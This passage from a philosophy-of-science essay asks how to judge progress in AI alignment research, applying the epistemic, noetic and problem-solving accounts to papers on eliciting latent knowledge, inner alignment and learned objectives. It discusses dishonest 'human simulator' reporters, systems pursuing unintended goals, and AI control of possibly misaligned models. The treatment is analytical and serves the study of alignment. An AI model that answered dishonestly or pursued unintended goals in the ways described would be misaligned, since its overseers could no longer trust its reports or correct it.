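It may not be necessary either. Suppose a biologist publishes a sound study of how far male midges fly for food, and a few years later she and all her readers have died or forgotten it. Another biologist finds the paper with a quick search and uses it. Bird thinks the community knew the answer throughout, whereas Jennifer Lackey thinks it was only in a position to know. Ross thinks the community had settled the question either way, just as someone who writes down a restaurant's phone number and forgets it has finished looking for the number.

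Much of science falls between ignorance and knowledge. When Galileo published telescopic evidence in 1610 that the moon has mountains and craters, some astronomers said the telescope produced the marks, and others said a perfect transparent surface covered them. The community did not yet believe Galileo, so it could not know he was right, but it would be odd to say that astronomy had made no progress. Ross identifies three ways to make partial progress in such cases: wondering about an important new question, acquiring evidence for the right answer, and becoming more confident in that answer.

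A group wonders about a question, in this sense, when it formulates the question and makes some commitment to pursuing it. For example, once archaeologists had established that Neanderthals controlled fire, wondering whether they could start fires or only used natural ones was further progress. Bird might reply that whatever helps scientists towards knowledge is itself knowledge, since he is sympathetic to the view that all evidence is knowledge. Ross answers that there is no good reason to count asking a question as a form of knowing.

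All three test papers formulate questions, and other researchers have pursued at least some of those questions. *The Hot Mess of AI* also provides experimental evidence. *Eliciting latent knowledge* provides counterexamples, which mostly reduce confidence that good training scores guarantee honest answers. Ross is unsure whether merely losing confidence in a false belief is progress, but his doubt concerns cases where nobody gains evidence or reopens the question, and *Eliciting latent knowledge* provides evidence and reopens the question. On Ross's account, "Tuesday alignment" is not progress, because only worthwhile questions count. Like Bird, he needs a further standard for deciding which questions are worthwhile.

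### If nobody ever answers the question

Ross says that these stages are progress in their own right. He contrasts them with making a research group's morning coffee, which may help its members discover something but is not itself an intellectual advance. The contrast is intuitive because a question, unlike the coffee, determines what the researchers are trying to find out. But he credits a new question because asking it is the first step towards answering it, which sounds like a reason to say that it promotes progress rather than that it is progress itself.

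Dellsén's test is to imagine the question without its effects. Suppose a field formulates an excellent question on its last day, and nobody ever takes it up. The field may end in a slightly better state than it would have without the question, if knowing what one doesn't know is worth something. But that improvement seems to be knowledge of a gap, which Bird's account already covers. Ross could point out that a community seems to go backwards when it stops asking an interesting question, even if it had no opinion about the answer. The view that good questions promote progress rather than constitute it explains this equally well, because a neglected question is less likely to get an answer.

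The credit for posing a question does not depend on whether anyone answers it. If asking is partial progress, a community that never settles the question has still made some progress. If asking only promotes progress, it still deserves credit when the question had a fair chance of leading to progress, even if it never did.

Defining a question can't bring anyone closer to answering it if no answer is possible. "How can developers train a reporter that is honest in every possible case?" may have no answer, because it presupposes that there is a way. Researchers who want credit for asking about a worst-case solution would do better to ask whether one exists, since a proof that none does would also answer that question.

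### Problems as constraints

Stating a problem and solving it may be more alike than they have seemed so far. Nickles (1978) raised this possibility in *Scientific Problems and Constraints* by asking how far the constraints on a solution determine the problem itself. Banville (2018) explains in *A Practical and Practice-Sensitive Account of Science as Problem-Solving* that by 1981 Nickles held that a problem consists of all the constraints on its solution, plus the demand that somebody find that solution.

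Constraints explain how people can search for an answer they don't yet have. Someone doing a crossword doesn't know the missing word, but may know that it has seven letters and means "stubborn". These constraints narrow the possible answers and let the solver recognise the right one. If every new constraint rules out some wrong answers, stating a problem more precisely seems to partly solve it.

Adding a constraint to a problem sometimes solves part of it. If a crossword solver learns from a crossing word that the third letter of a seven-letter answer is R, that constraint also supplies a seventh of the answer. But learning that the answer is not "awkward" rules out one word without supplying any letters. Both constraints exclude candidates, so exclusion alone doesn't show that anyone has solved part of the problem.

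Nickles chose a case from physics, the blackbody radiation problem between 1859 and 1900. A blackbody absorbs all the radiation that reaches it, and the radiation it gives off depends only on its temperature. The problem was to find u(ν, T), the energy density of the radiation at each frequency ν and temperature T. In 1879, Josef Stefan inferred from measurements that the total energy is proportional to T⁴, and five years later Ludwig Boltzmann derived this from thermodynamics. In 1893, Wilhelm Wien showed that the unknown function must have the form

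u(ν, T) = ν³ f(ν/T).

Wien, in *On the Laws of Thermal Radiation*, recalled deriving this displacement law from known physical laws. It left f open, but it replaced an unknown function of two variables with an unknown function of one. Doubling both the frequency and the temperature leaves ν/T unchanged and multiplies ν³ by 8, so

u(2ν, 2T) = 8u(ν, T).

Anyone who had measured the whole spectrum at 1,000 kelvin could therefore calculate it at any other temperature. Wien had added a constraint and solved part of the problem at the same time.

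The law also shows why it is a mistake to count constraints. Adding up the energy over all frequencies, with x = ν/T, gives

∫ ν³ f(ν/T) dν = T⁴ ∫ x³ f(x) dx.

If the last integral is finite, the total is proportional to T⁴, so Wien's constraint already contains nearly all of Stefan's. Listing both makes the problem look more constrained than it is.

These constraints did not lead physicists straight to the answer either. Infinitely many functions f satisfy both laws, although it had seemed very likely that thermodynamics would yield the whole curve, according to the University of Virginia's *Planck’s Route to the Black Body Radiation Formula and Quantization*. Wien proposed one such function in 1896, f(x) = ae^(−bx), where a and b are constants, but it turned out to be only an approximation. Max Planck's formula of 1900, f(x) = a/(e^(bx) − 1), has the same general form and fits at all frequencies.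 Because both formulas satisfy the constraints, physicists needed measurements at low frequencies to choose between them.

### Finding a constraint and adding one

Banville reports that Nickles considered two problems different if their constraints differ. Adding a constraint therefore seems to replace a problem instead of sharpening it. But Nickles also held that a problem can have constraints nobody has noticed, so researchers can discover more about a problem without changing it. Wien did this when he derived his law from already accepted physics.

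*Eliciting latent knowledge* both chooses a constraint and derives one. It chooses the worst-case requirement, and the breaker's reply about dictionaries reveals a constraint that follows from it. The derived constraint excludes nothing that the original requirement allowed, but it shows that certain proposals could never have met that requirement. The worst-case requirement also excludes methods that might work in practice. Excluding them solves no part of the practical problem and may rule out its solution.

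The other two papers add less. The distinction between outer and inner alignment shows that a solution must control the objective a network learns as well as the one developers reward, which rules out proposals that deal only with rewards. The definition of error-incoherence rules out no proposals until someone adds a requirement, such as that a system's error-incoherence stay below 0.2.

### How much excluding wrong answers helps

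Suppose a laboratory has 16 proposals for training an honest reporter and knows that exactly one of them works. A sharper problem statement then reveals constraints that exclude 14. If researchers test the proposals in random order, the average number of tests needed to reach the one that works falls from 8.5 to 1.5. Nobody has found the right proposal yet, but the sharper statement has clearly removed much of the work of finding it.

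In alignment, though, nobody knows that the right answer is on the list. Suppose instead that there is a 60 per cent chance that none of the 16 works, and that the remaining 40 per cent is spread evenly over them. Excluding the same 14 now has a very different effect:

| | One of the 16 certainly works | 60% chance that none works |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for each proposal at first | 6.25% | 2.5% |
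| Chance for each of the two survivors | 50% | 3.8% |
| Chance that neither survivor works | 0% | 92.3% |

In the second case, excluding 14 proposals mainly shows that researchers need a new idea. This saves them from wasting time on the old ones but brings them little closer to finding a new one. The number excluded is also easy to inflate, because anyone can list a thousand trivial variants of a bad proposal and rule them all out with one argument.

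Excluding answers solves part of a problem only if it makes the rest easier to solve. Wien's law meets this condition because it let physicists calculate one spectrum from another, which reduced what they still had to find. The breaker's victories in ELK meet it to some extent, since builders no longer need to try a simple penalty on complicated reporters. But builders still have an unlimited range of other strategies to try, and no comparable way to get from a partial success to a complete one.

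A problem's definition can also exclude too much. *Overdetermined problems in science* (1978) describes problems that have no solution compatible with accepted belief and practice, which scientists resolve by changing something they had taken for granted. Blackbody radiation became such a problem. Classical assumptions about how energy is shared among frequencies implied an infinite total, so a physicist who kept every classical constraint would have had a precisely defined problem with no solution. Planck derived his formula by treating energy as coming in discrete amounts.

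There may be no training strategy that meets all the requirements for ELK. If so, the requirements exclude every proposal, including the best one available. A proof of that would still be useful, because researchers would then know that they had to give up a requirement, such as the demand that a strategy work for every possible predictor.

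## Does a sharper problem statement increase understanding?

On Dellsén's noetic account, science progresses when it enables people to understand a phenomenon better. A proof that no training strategy meets all the requirements for ELK could therefore be progress. It would leave the problem unsolved, but it would help researchers understand why their strategies kept failing.

Dellsén proposed in 2016 that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world than they could before. Someone who can tell from a barometer when storms are coming has some understanding of the weather, even if they can't say why storms form. A partly false theory can also provide understanding, as long as the parts that do the explaining or predicting are true.

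In 2021, Dellsén defined understanding by what lies behind these abilities. People understand a phenomenon to the extent that they grasp an accurate and comprehensive dependency model of it, which represents what the phenomenon depends on and what it doesn't. Dellsén, in *The Noetic Approach*, gives the example of a pendulum making small swings. If L is its length and g is the acceleration due to gravity, each full swing takes a time

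T ≈ 2π√(L/g).

A pendulum one metre long takes about two seconds to swing back and forth, and one four metres long takes about four. Mass doesn't appear in the formula for this time, so a heavier weight would make no difference. Learning this improves our understanding of pendulums, although mass can't explain why any pendulum takes as long as it does.

Dellsén also changed his mind about whose understanding matters. In the later version, progress occurs when research changes the publicly available information in a way that enables relevant members of society, including non-scientists, to understand something better. If a company's researchers make a discovery and keep it secret, science has not progressed, however much the researchers understand. A published result can count as progress before anyone reads it. So on the noetic account, unlike Laudan's, the imaginary 2012 blog post about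 "objective" can count as progress as soon as it is published, if it counts as research and would help people understand something.

### Brownian motion and storks

In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown noticed that small particles suspended in a liquid move at random. He didn't explain why, so on the noetic account his discovery promoted progress without constituting it. Einstein explained the movement in 1905, using the theory that heat is the motion of molecules.

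Dellsén uses Einstein's paper as a case of understanding without knowledge. In *Understanding and scientific progress*, Emmerson (2022) quotes Einstein's caveat that his information about Brownian motion was too imprecise for him to judge whether it was the movement he was describing. Einstein's explanation was also highly speculative at the time. If he wasn't justified in believing it, on Bird's account there was no progress until somebody found better evidence, but on the noetic account there was progress in 1905 because the explanation was correct.

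Knowledge can also grow without understanding. Between 2000 and 2009, margarine consumption in the United States was almost perfectly correlated with the divorce rate in Maine (r = 0.9926). Someone who learns this gains knowledge but learns nothing about what either margarine consumption or divorce depends on. Dellsén therefore denies that discovering the correlation is scientific progress.

The best-known correlation of this kind is between storks and babies. In *Storks Deliver Babies (p = 0.008)* (2000), Robert Matthews reported that, among 17 European countries, those with more breeding storks tended to have more births, with a correlation of 0.62. Dellsén calls a correlation entirely spurious only if neither variable depends on the other and no third thing affects both. Storks are a less clear case of this than margarine, because large countries tend to have more storks and more births.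 The stork correlation could therefore promote progress by prompting somebody to look for the third thing, which the margarine correlation presumably couldn't do.

Spurious patterns are also unavoidable in large amounts of data. Sterpetti (2018), in *The Noetic Account of Scientific Progress and the Factivity of Understanding*, illustrates this with strings of zeros and ones. The string 01100110 contains no three equally spaced digits that match. If we add a 0, the first, fifth and ninth digits match, and if we add a 1, the third, sixth and ninth do. Every string of nine zeros and ones contains such a pattern, however it was produced. The larger a database is, the more meaningless patterns researchers have to discard before they find a real dependence. Anyone who searches millions of chatbot answers for correlations will have this problem.

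### What a trained system's behaviour depends on

Dellsén doesn't discuss alignment, so what follows applies his account without his authority. Before *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a researcher might have had this simple dependency model of a trained system:

training objective → behaviour

After reading the paper, the same researcher might have had this one:

training objective + training data → learned objective → behaviour

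The two models disagree about the agent that developers train to reach red doors:

| Change | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the agent for something other than reaching doors | Behaviour changes | Behaviour changes |
| Keep the reward, but use doors of many colours in training | Behaviour stays the same | The agent is less likely to end up chasing red things |
| Keep the training, but test the agent on a blue door | The agent goes to the door | It depends on whether the agent learned to seek doors or red things |

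The second model is more comprehensive because it includes the training data. It is also more accurate about any system that would have behaved differently if developers had trained it on different data with the same objective.

The model may still be wrong to place a learned objective between training and behaviour. Doing so implies that training affects behaviour through what the system comes to aim at. Two agents with the same learned objective, skills and beliefs about their surroundings should then act alike, even if their training was quite different. But an agent might learn only separate habits, such as turning left at a junction and speeding up near anything red. No single objective would connect its training to its behaviour, and someone could change one habit without changing the others.

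If trained systems are like this, the second model is right that the data matter but wrong about what lies between training and behaviour. It may still improve on the first model, but it would be less accurate than a third model that connected the objective and the data directly to behaviour and left out what lies between. A researcher who relied on the second model might waste years looking inside networks for objectives that aren't there, or wrongly expect an agent that chases red things in one maze to chase them in every maze.

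So on the noetic account, how much progress the paper made in 2019 depends on facts about neural networks that nobody knew at the time. The answer may also differ between systems, since some could have a distinct learned objective while others have only heuristics.

Other parts of the paper are less exposed to this risk. Two objectives that produce the same behaviour in training will get the same score, much as two pendulums of the same length take the same time to swing whatever they weigh. Researchers learn from this that the score does not depend on which of the two objectives a model has, and this would be true even if mesa-optimizers turned out to be rare.

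The toy model of varied environments contains similar information. If x bits of search use up x² bits of optimisation power, as before, the best amount of search with N variants is N/2 bits, provided the developers have enough optimisation power for that much search. With 10 variants, doubling that power from 1,000 bits to 2,000 raises the power applied to each variant from 102.5 bits to 202.5, but the best amount of search is still 5 bits. In the toy model, then, the best amount of search depends on how varied the environments are but, beyond a certain point, not on how much optimisation power the developers have.

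It doesn't follow that real training works this way. Dellsén thinks a deliberately false assumption can increase understanding when it highlights that some factor is irrelevant. For example, the usual derivation of Boyle's law, which says that a gas's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume, assumes that gas molecules never collide. They do collide, but the false assumption highlights that the law holds anyway. Nobody has shown that the toy model's assumptions are harmless in this way.

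The same question arises for *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which imagines a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net. If training would be just as likely to produce a human simulator with any other kind of network, the simplification is like the one about gas molecules. But if real networks tend to develop concepts close to human ones, the example leaves out something very important.

On the noetic account, people also make progress when they draw out the consequences of what they already accept. For example, someone who works through Newton's explanation of Kepler's laws learns what the planets' motions depend on, even though adding a conclusion that accepted theories already entail leaves their combined content unchanged and so cannot bring them closer to the truth. Much of *Risks from Learned Optimization* similarly draws out the consequences of familiar facts about how developers select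 networks by their scores.

### Sorting failures by their causes

Splitting alignment failures into outer and inner ones is a kind of classification, and for Dellsén a classification is progress when it shows what the behaviour of the things classified depends on. The periodic table does this when it groups together the noble gases, whose similar atomic structure makes them all unreactive. Sorting everything in the universe by whether it lies within ten metres of Dellsén's nose would not show what anything's behaviour depends on.

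Classifying species is a harder case, and biologists have disagreed about how to do it. Cladists group species by common ancestry, which puts crocodiles with birds, while pheneticists group them by overall similarity, which puts crocodiles with lizards. Dellsén thinks a cladistic scheme constitutes progress because it conveys how species are causally related, whereas a phenetic scheme mostly promotes progress by giving biologists a neutral description from which they can work out the causal relations later.

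Distinctions in alignment research differ in much the same way:

| Distinction | What it sorts by | On the noetic account |
|---|---|---|
| Outer and inner alignment failures | Whether the fault lies in the training objective or in what the system learned from it | Constitutes progress, if systems do have learned objectives |
| Direct translator and human simulator | Whether the answer depends on what happened or on what a person would believe | Constitutes progress on why training can produce dishonest reporters |
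| Bias and variance | Whether errors are consistent or scattered | Mostly promotes progress |
| "Tuesday alignment" and alignment on other days | The day of the week | Neither |

The last row shows an advantage over Bird's account, which had to count a trivial truth about "Tuesday alignment" as new knowledge. That truth adds nothing to anyone's understanding of AI systems unless something about them depends on the day of the week.

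Bias and variance describe the pattern of a model's errors but not their causes, so the distinction resembles a phenetic scheme. The critics who complained that *The Hot Mess of AI* lumps together failures with different causes were in effect asking for something more like a cladistic one. But the paper's findings about averaging and longer reasoning do provide some information about what the errors depend on, and they can constitute progress even though nobody has fully explained them.

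Dellsén's remark that forming a concept would arguably only promote progress is consistent with these verdicts. A new term by itself doesn't show what depends on what, but a published classification usually does, because it includes reasons for drawing the lines where it does.

### Can one understand a problem?

People who work on alignment might want to understand a particular AI system or the alignment problem itself. An engineer could know exactly why one chatbot flatters its users and still have no idea how to train the next one differently. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, by contrast, explains nothing about any existing system, but anyone who reads it will better understand why certain ways of training an honest reporter might fail.

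The noetic account clearly covers the engineer. It less clearly covers the problem, because Dellsén says that the object of understanding is a part of the world, not a representation of it such as a theory or concept. In the 1970s the philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro suggested supplementing Laudan's account with progress in the intelligibility of theoretical concepts, which he called "growth of understanding". Dellsén insists that he means something else by understanding. A paper that only makes the word "alignment" easier to grasp could therefore count as progress in its own right for Finocchiaro, but not for Dellsén.

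One can avoid this problem by taking the topic to be why attempts to align a system succeed or fail. Whether an attempt succeeds is a fact about the world and has causes, whereas the question "How can developers get a system to pursue the intended goal?" doesn't depend on anything in the way a pendulum's swing does. For example, the breaker's reply about dictionaries implies that whether a penalty on complexity favours honesty depends on the predictor's size and concepts. If that is right, it is progress in understanding why attempts at alignment fail.

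The report's appendix, by contrast, lists requirements that Christiano and colleagues chose, such as that an honest model run about as fast as the original. This requirement doesn't describe how anything depends on anything else, so it can't be accurate or inaccurate. It may promote progress by helping researchers look for the right thing. But the list is the most purely definitional part of the report, and so it counts least as progress on the noetic account.

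Dellsén also gives some credit for noticing a problem, treating it as a special case of promoting progress. One example is chronic fatigue syndrome, which doctors came to recognise as a distinct disease while its causes were still unclear. A disease has to be identified before anyone can come to understand it, so identifying it enables progress.

### Progress in philosophy

Some questions in alignment are philosophical, such as what it would mean for a model to know something. In *Thinking about Progress*, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton extend the main accounts of scientific progress to philosophy without choosing between them. On the noetic version, philosophers make progress on the nature of knowledge when they become better able to explain what makes a state of mind knowledge, or to predict which states would count as knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* makes little progress of this kind,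 because it leaves "know" undefined.

The philosopher Justin Weinberg has suggested that philosophy progresses mainly by creating questions, not by agreeing on answers. In a footnote, Dellsén and colleagues say that somebody "might well" reply that better questions may promote progress without constituting it, which would explain why Weinberg's suggestion sounds partly right. They go no further than that, but the reply fits the noetic account, since a question has no accuracy to improve.

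A problem statement can do more than ask a question, though. Daniel Stoljar, who is moderately optimistic about philosophical progress, thinks that many big philosophical problems consist of three claims that cannot all be true. One can put the problem of inner alignment in the same form:

- A trained system has an objective.
- If a trained system has an objective, its training objective determines what that is.
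- If a trained system has an objective, its training objective does not determine what that is.

Hubinger and colleagues in effect reject the second claim. Someone who thinks networks have only habits will reject the first. Stoljar counts such rejections as solutions, and his critics complain that they are disappointingly negative. Dellsén and colleagues suggest that both sides may be right, because a negative answer can be progress, but less than a more informative one. This seems true of inner alignment, where learning that the training objective doesn't determine what a system will pursue is progress, but much less than learning what does would be.

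*Putting explanation first* (Emmerson, 2023) notes that pessimists about philosophy typically point out that philosophers rarely agree and that new theories rarely supersede old ones. On the noetic account, neither complaint shows that philosophy makes no progress, because a published argument can enable people to understand something even if half of its readers reject it. This matters for alignment, where there is little agreement about what the central problems are.

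### Deconfusion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute explicitly aimed its research at something very like understanding. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares, then its executive director, called this aim "deconfusion", by which he meant making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident.

One of his examples is infinity. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, but an ordinary student today can avoid the confusion by learning concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out later. On Cantor's approach, two collections are the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. If we add eight new objects to the endless list 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can pair the new objects with the numbers 1 to 8 and each old number n with n + 8. Nothing is left over,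 so the enlarged collection is the same size as the original list. With a finite list, the pairing would run out of numbers.

This fits the noetic account fairly well. Whether adding eight things makes a collection bigger depends on whether the collection is finite. This dependence isn't causal, but Dellsén allows for non-causal dependence, such as the way a spring's stiffness depends on its material and number of coils.

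Soares also gives examples from early discussions of AI risk. People used to say that a machine clever enough to kill everyone would also be clever enough to see that it shouldn't. This assumes that a system's goals depend on its intelligence. Bostrom later argued in *Superintelligence* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. If he is right, his readers can remove the arrow from intelligence to goals in their dependency model, which increases their understanding even though it doesn't show how to give a machine good goals.

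But deconfusion mainly requires coherence, while understanding on the noetic account requires accuracy, so it's possible to have one without the other. Darwin's theory of gemmules was coherent enough for biologists to discuss without talking nonsense, but it was wrong about how heredity works, so on the noetic account it conveyed little understanding of heredity. Conversely, someone who predicts storms with a barometer understands the weather a little, even if everything they say about air pressure is muddled.

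The two also differ about secrecy. In the same post, Soares announced that the institute would keep most of its new results private unless it specifically decided to release them, partly because it feared that some could speed up the development of dangerous AI. On the 2021 version of the noetic account, a result that stays private can promote progress, for example by leading to something the institute publishes, but it cannot constitute progress. Dellsén could still say that researchers with good reasons for caution may be right overall to keep a result private, even though science would have progressed more if they had published it.

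The institute has since become much less hopeful about this programme. In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, it reported limited progress on the directions it had begun in 2017 and said its research leaders were looking for more promising ones. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it put policy and communications ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. These judgments are about whether the work would lead to a solution, so they count heavily against the claim that it promoted a great deal of progress. They are much weaker evidence about whether the parts the institute published helped people to understand anything.

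### Understanding without knowledge

Deconfusion can make people feel much less confused without making them any less wrong. On the noetic account, a feeling of understanding doesn't count unless the dependency model is accurate. Medieval doctors presumably felt they understood why bloodletting cured most diseases, but their theories conveyed no understanding, because bloodletting doesn't cure most diseases. However, the account doesn't help researchers tell whether their own feeling of understanding comes from an accurate model. They could find a clear diagram with a learned objective in the middle satisfying even if networks don't have learned objectives.

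Bird has a different objection, that genuine understanding is just a kind of knowledge. He says that to understand something is to know what causes, processes or laws brought it about. But as Dellsén and colleagues point out, even if he is right, the noetic account would still differ from his own. It would be a more demanding version of the epistemic account, on which only some knowledge is progress, and it would still exclude the margarine and "Tuesday alignment" examples.

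The treatment of lucky guesses would change, but Emmerson thinks Dellsén's examples fail on this point. He borrows an argument from the epistemologist Stephen Grimm. Suppose you learn why the Comanche dominated the Southern Plains from an accurate library book, when nearly every other book on the subject is full of mistakes. If the book's author did shoddy research and happened to be right, Grimm thinks you neither know nor understand why. If the author was a careful expert, he thinks you both know and understand why, because luck affected only your choice of book, not its accuracy. Emmerson argues that Einstein's case is similar. Once we fill in the details, Einstein had either both knowledge and understanding or neither, and Emmerson thinks he had neither.

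Dellsén has said that anyone who thinks understanding requires justification can read his account as being about "understanding-sans-justification". This substitution is legitimate because the question is which changes are improvements, and the ordinary meaning of "understanding" doesn't settle that. In the 2021 version, Einstein's state of mind also matters less than whether his paper enabled its readers to grasp a correct model of Brownian motion, which it did.

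A conjecture can be correct without readers having any way to know it. If ten alignment researchers published incompatible conjectures about what determines a network's learned objective, each with equally weak evidence, and one was right, then on the noetic account that one would be progress from the day it appeared. Dellsén concedes that without confirmation nobody could tell an accurate model from its inaccurate rivals, so people would seldom use it. It seems odd to say that the correct paper has enabled people to understand something when they have no reason to prefer it to the other nine. Perhaps the best reply is that the paper enabled a little understanding, and that whoever confirms it will enable a great deal more.

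Park (2019) defends the epistemic account and also objects to a notion of understanding that requires no belief. A novelist might describe an imaginary engine so well that readers grasp how its parts depend on each other without believing the description. If such an engine existed, the novel would contain an accurate dependency model. Dellsén's definition counts only information from scientific research, so it excludes the novel. Some informal writing about hypothetical AI systems is harder to classify.

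Requiring justification has awkward results too. Experts usually disagree for a time while they are moving from one theory to another, and many philosophers think that disagreement among equally competent experts makes each less justified in their own view. If progress required justification, the progress that scientists made with the old theory would shrink during the dispute and reappear when it ended. Dellsén's point about fields with a poor record applies to the study of heredity, where several theories had already failed by the time Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri proposed in 1902–1904 that chromosomes carry hereditary traits. Dellsén thinks publishing the chromosome theory was progress all the same. Alignment research has both persistent disagreement and a long list of failed proposals, so strictly requiring justification would leave very little progress in it beyond the secure claims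 about what is possible.

Sterpetti's main objection is to the requirement that the essential parts of a theory be true before it can provide understanding. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are both extremely successful, but they are incompatible, so at least one of them is false. Under this requirement, perhaps only one of them has provided any understanding, and nobody knows which. Sterpetti suggests that the noetic account might be better if it required only that a theory be effective, by producing correct predictions, successful applications and fertile ideas.

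On that version, the model with a learned objective in the middle would be progress as long as it led researchers to do useful things, such as varying their training data, even if no network had an objective. This makes the account much more like Shan's and makes false but fruitful theories harder to exclude. The 2021 definition offers a less drastic solution, because accuracy comes in degrees. General relativity can be accurate about what Mercury's orbit depends on even if it is wrong about what happens inside a black hole. Likewise, the model of a trained system can be right about the data and wrong about the objective, and the paper that introduced it would then deserve credit only for the part about the data.

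## Do accounts drawn from established sciences fit alignment research?

Philosophers have tested their accounts of progress mostly on physics, chemistry and biology. Researchers in those fields usually agree on what needs explaining, and they often want an explanation for its own sake. Alignment researchers disagree about which problems are central, and many of them want a method that works before powerful AI systems do serious harm. Either difference could make an account that fits those sciences a poor guide to alignment research.

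### Does alignment have a paradigm?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that a mature science has a paradigm, a shared framework that settles what its scientists study, which methods they trust and which problems they should solve. He called the everyday work of solving those problems normal science. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Pure Science and the Problem of Progress*, points out that a paradigm gives scientists a clear way to measure progress for as long as they keep it. When a revolution replaces the paradigm, the list of problems changes. For example, chemists after Lavoisier set aside the question of why metals are shiny and malleable, which earlier chemists had wanted to answer. Kuhn therefore struggled to say in what sense a new paradigm solves more problems than the old one.

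Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools start from different assumptions and argue about the basics. Some people in AI safety think their field is still at this "pre-paradigmatic" stage. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* reports from memory that the alignment researcher John Wentworth said the field had no good paradigm. Wentworth works on natural abstractions, concepts that many different kinds of mind would supposedly arrive at. He expected this work to lead to a better paradigm and guessed that the right one was perhaps three paradigms away.

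*There is no royal road to alignment*, an essay by someone who has worked in philosophy of science for years, also calls AI safety pre-paradigmatic, partly because researchers cannot yet observe the technology they are trying to make safe. But its author suspects that alignment only looks unique from the inside, much as people think their inner life is unique until others describe theirs. Theory has often come before observation in the history of science, so alignment may be less unusual than its researchers think.

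Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who studies how different fields produce knowledge, found it harder to tell what a paper contributes in alignment than in complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers. A trained reader of complexity theory can tell from the type of result a paper proves, but in alignment Shimi's best clue was often the author's name.

Shimi nevertheless opposes a single paradigm for the whole field, and he considers two ways of getting one. Everybody could study a basic concept such as agency, hoping that fully understanding it would make alignment easy. But a field's first paradigm has rarely suited the questions that later scientists considered fundamental, and replacing it has taken decades at best. If powerful AI might arrive sooner than that, relying on one concept is too risky. Alternatively, everybody could agree on one statement of the problem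 and start solving it. Shimi thinks nobody knows enough to choose the statement yet, and that once researchers had chosen one, they would stop valuing work that might improve it.

Shimi instead sorts research by which part of the phrase "make AIs well-behaved" it addresses. Some work studies what the AIs will be like, some studies what "well-behaved" should mean, and some tries to solve the problem given answers to both questions. Inner alignment, for example, is part of what "well-behaved" means, but it only makes sense if a learning algorithm produces the AIs by gradually adjusting them. Readers objected that hardly anyone was pushing for a single paradigm, and that his scheme was itself an attempt to supply one.

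Under this scheme, making the problem more precise is a recognised part of the field's work. Work of this kind isn't necessarily progress, because a bad definition of "well-behaved" would also fall into this category.

### One definition, two scores

Without a shared framework, the same restatement can look like progress to one group of researchers and a step backwards to another. In a simplified example, mathematicians in one tradition seek a general theory of agency, an account of what it is for any system to pursue goals, while experimenters in another train and test current models. Both groups read Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which refers to an objective represented inside the system.

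The mathematicians had been using "objective" loosely, and the definition brings them closer to a term they can prove theorems about. Suppose this removes a conceptual problem worth 4 points on Laudan's scoring (the weights here are invented). The experimenters had no ambiguity to remove, because they had used "objective" only for the training score, which they can calculate. If they adopt the definition, their theories will refer to something inside a network that they have no agreed way to measure. This clashes with their rule that every term in a theory should correspond to a measurement, so suppose they lose 3 points.

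Experimenters and mathematicians could reach the opposite verdicts on error-incoherence. It gives the experimenters a quantity they can compute, but the mathematicians may object that it replaces a question about goals with one about how much answers vary.

Laudan, unlike Kuhn, thought that rival traditions normally coexist, so he would not consider alignment defective for having several. He could say without contradiction that the definition of an optimizer is progress for the mathematicians but not for the experimenters. But a funder choosing between projects can't add one tradition's gain to the other's loss unless both weigh problems on the same scale. Comparing how fast the traditions solve problems isn't enough either, because each has its own list of problems.

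The two lists may overlap. The mathematicians and the experimenters would both like to explain why an agent chased red objects instead of going to a door, and if a definition helped the mathematicians explain it, the experimenters would have a reason to reconsider. This kind of agreement is harder to reach about systems more capable than any that exist, because two traditions could predict the same result for every test on current models and still disagree about whether the results will hold for later ones.

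Wentworth seems to have had a disagreement like this with Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI control, the effort to get useful work safely from AI systems even if they are misaligned. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* recounts, from uncertain memory, that Greenblatt valued control because it offered a plan that would help if people had to align superintelligent systems soon, while Wentworth doubted that it would lead to better paradigms. Greenblatt replied that he didn't remember the exchange but found it plausible, and that he would rather claim that control could help people get a huge amount of useful work out of AIs. Two people can agree on all the facts about a tradition and still rate it differently if one judges it by what it will do in the next few years and the other by what will replace it.

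*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar history for AI as a whole. Early researchers had no shared conception of intelligence, so their judgments of progress often made sense only within their own research programmes. What counted as intelligence also shifted as systems succeeded at tasks that had once seemed hard. One collection contains about 70 definitions of intelligence, and the paper suggests that a universal one is unlikely to emerge. It also suggests that debates would be more precise if people had separate words for the different things they mean by "intelligence". For instance, Geoffrey Hinton says that large language models are intelligent and Yann LeCun says they are not as smart as a cat, but the two researchers may be judging different abilities.

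Splitting alignment into outer and inner parts separates two meanings in this way. If the paper is right, such work is especially valuable where people lack a shared framework, because it shows them what they disagree about, even if it doesn't bring them closer to agreement.

The lack of a paradigm causes less trouble for the other accounts of progress. Whether trained networks have learned objectives doesn't depend on which tradition is asking, so both could come to know the answer, understand it or get closer to it, though they would still disagree about how much it matters.

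### What people can predict and control

Douglas thinks Kuhn's difficulty came from treating science as a search for theories, separate from practical needs. The biologist T. H. Huxley claimed in 1880 that applied science is nothing but pure science applied to particular problems, and by Kuhn's time this was the standard view. Douglas rejects it because attempts to apply a theory have often led to theoretical breakthroughs. She proposes to measure progress by people's growing capacity to predict, control, manipulate and intervene in the world.

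These capacities survive revolutions much better than theories do. People have lost explanations that once made sense of their place in the universe, but the only lost predictive capacity Douglas can think of is astrology, which hardly counts as one. Her account doesn't reduce science to technology, since astronomers have made progress by learning to predict more, even though they can't move the stars. She admits that it is hard to compare the worth of different new capacities, so the account shows only the direction of change.

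Douglas doesn't discuss alignment, but on her account a restatement counts as progress only if it enables people to predict or do something. Rival schools of alignment researchers could accept this standard, since people who disagree about what a goal is can often agree about whether a model did what its developers predicted.

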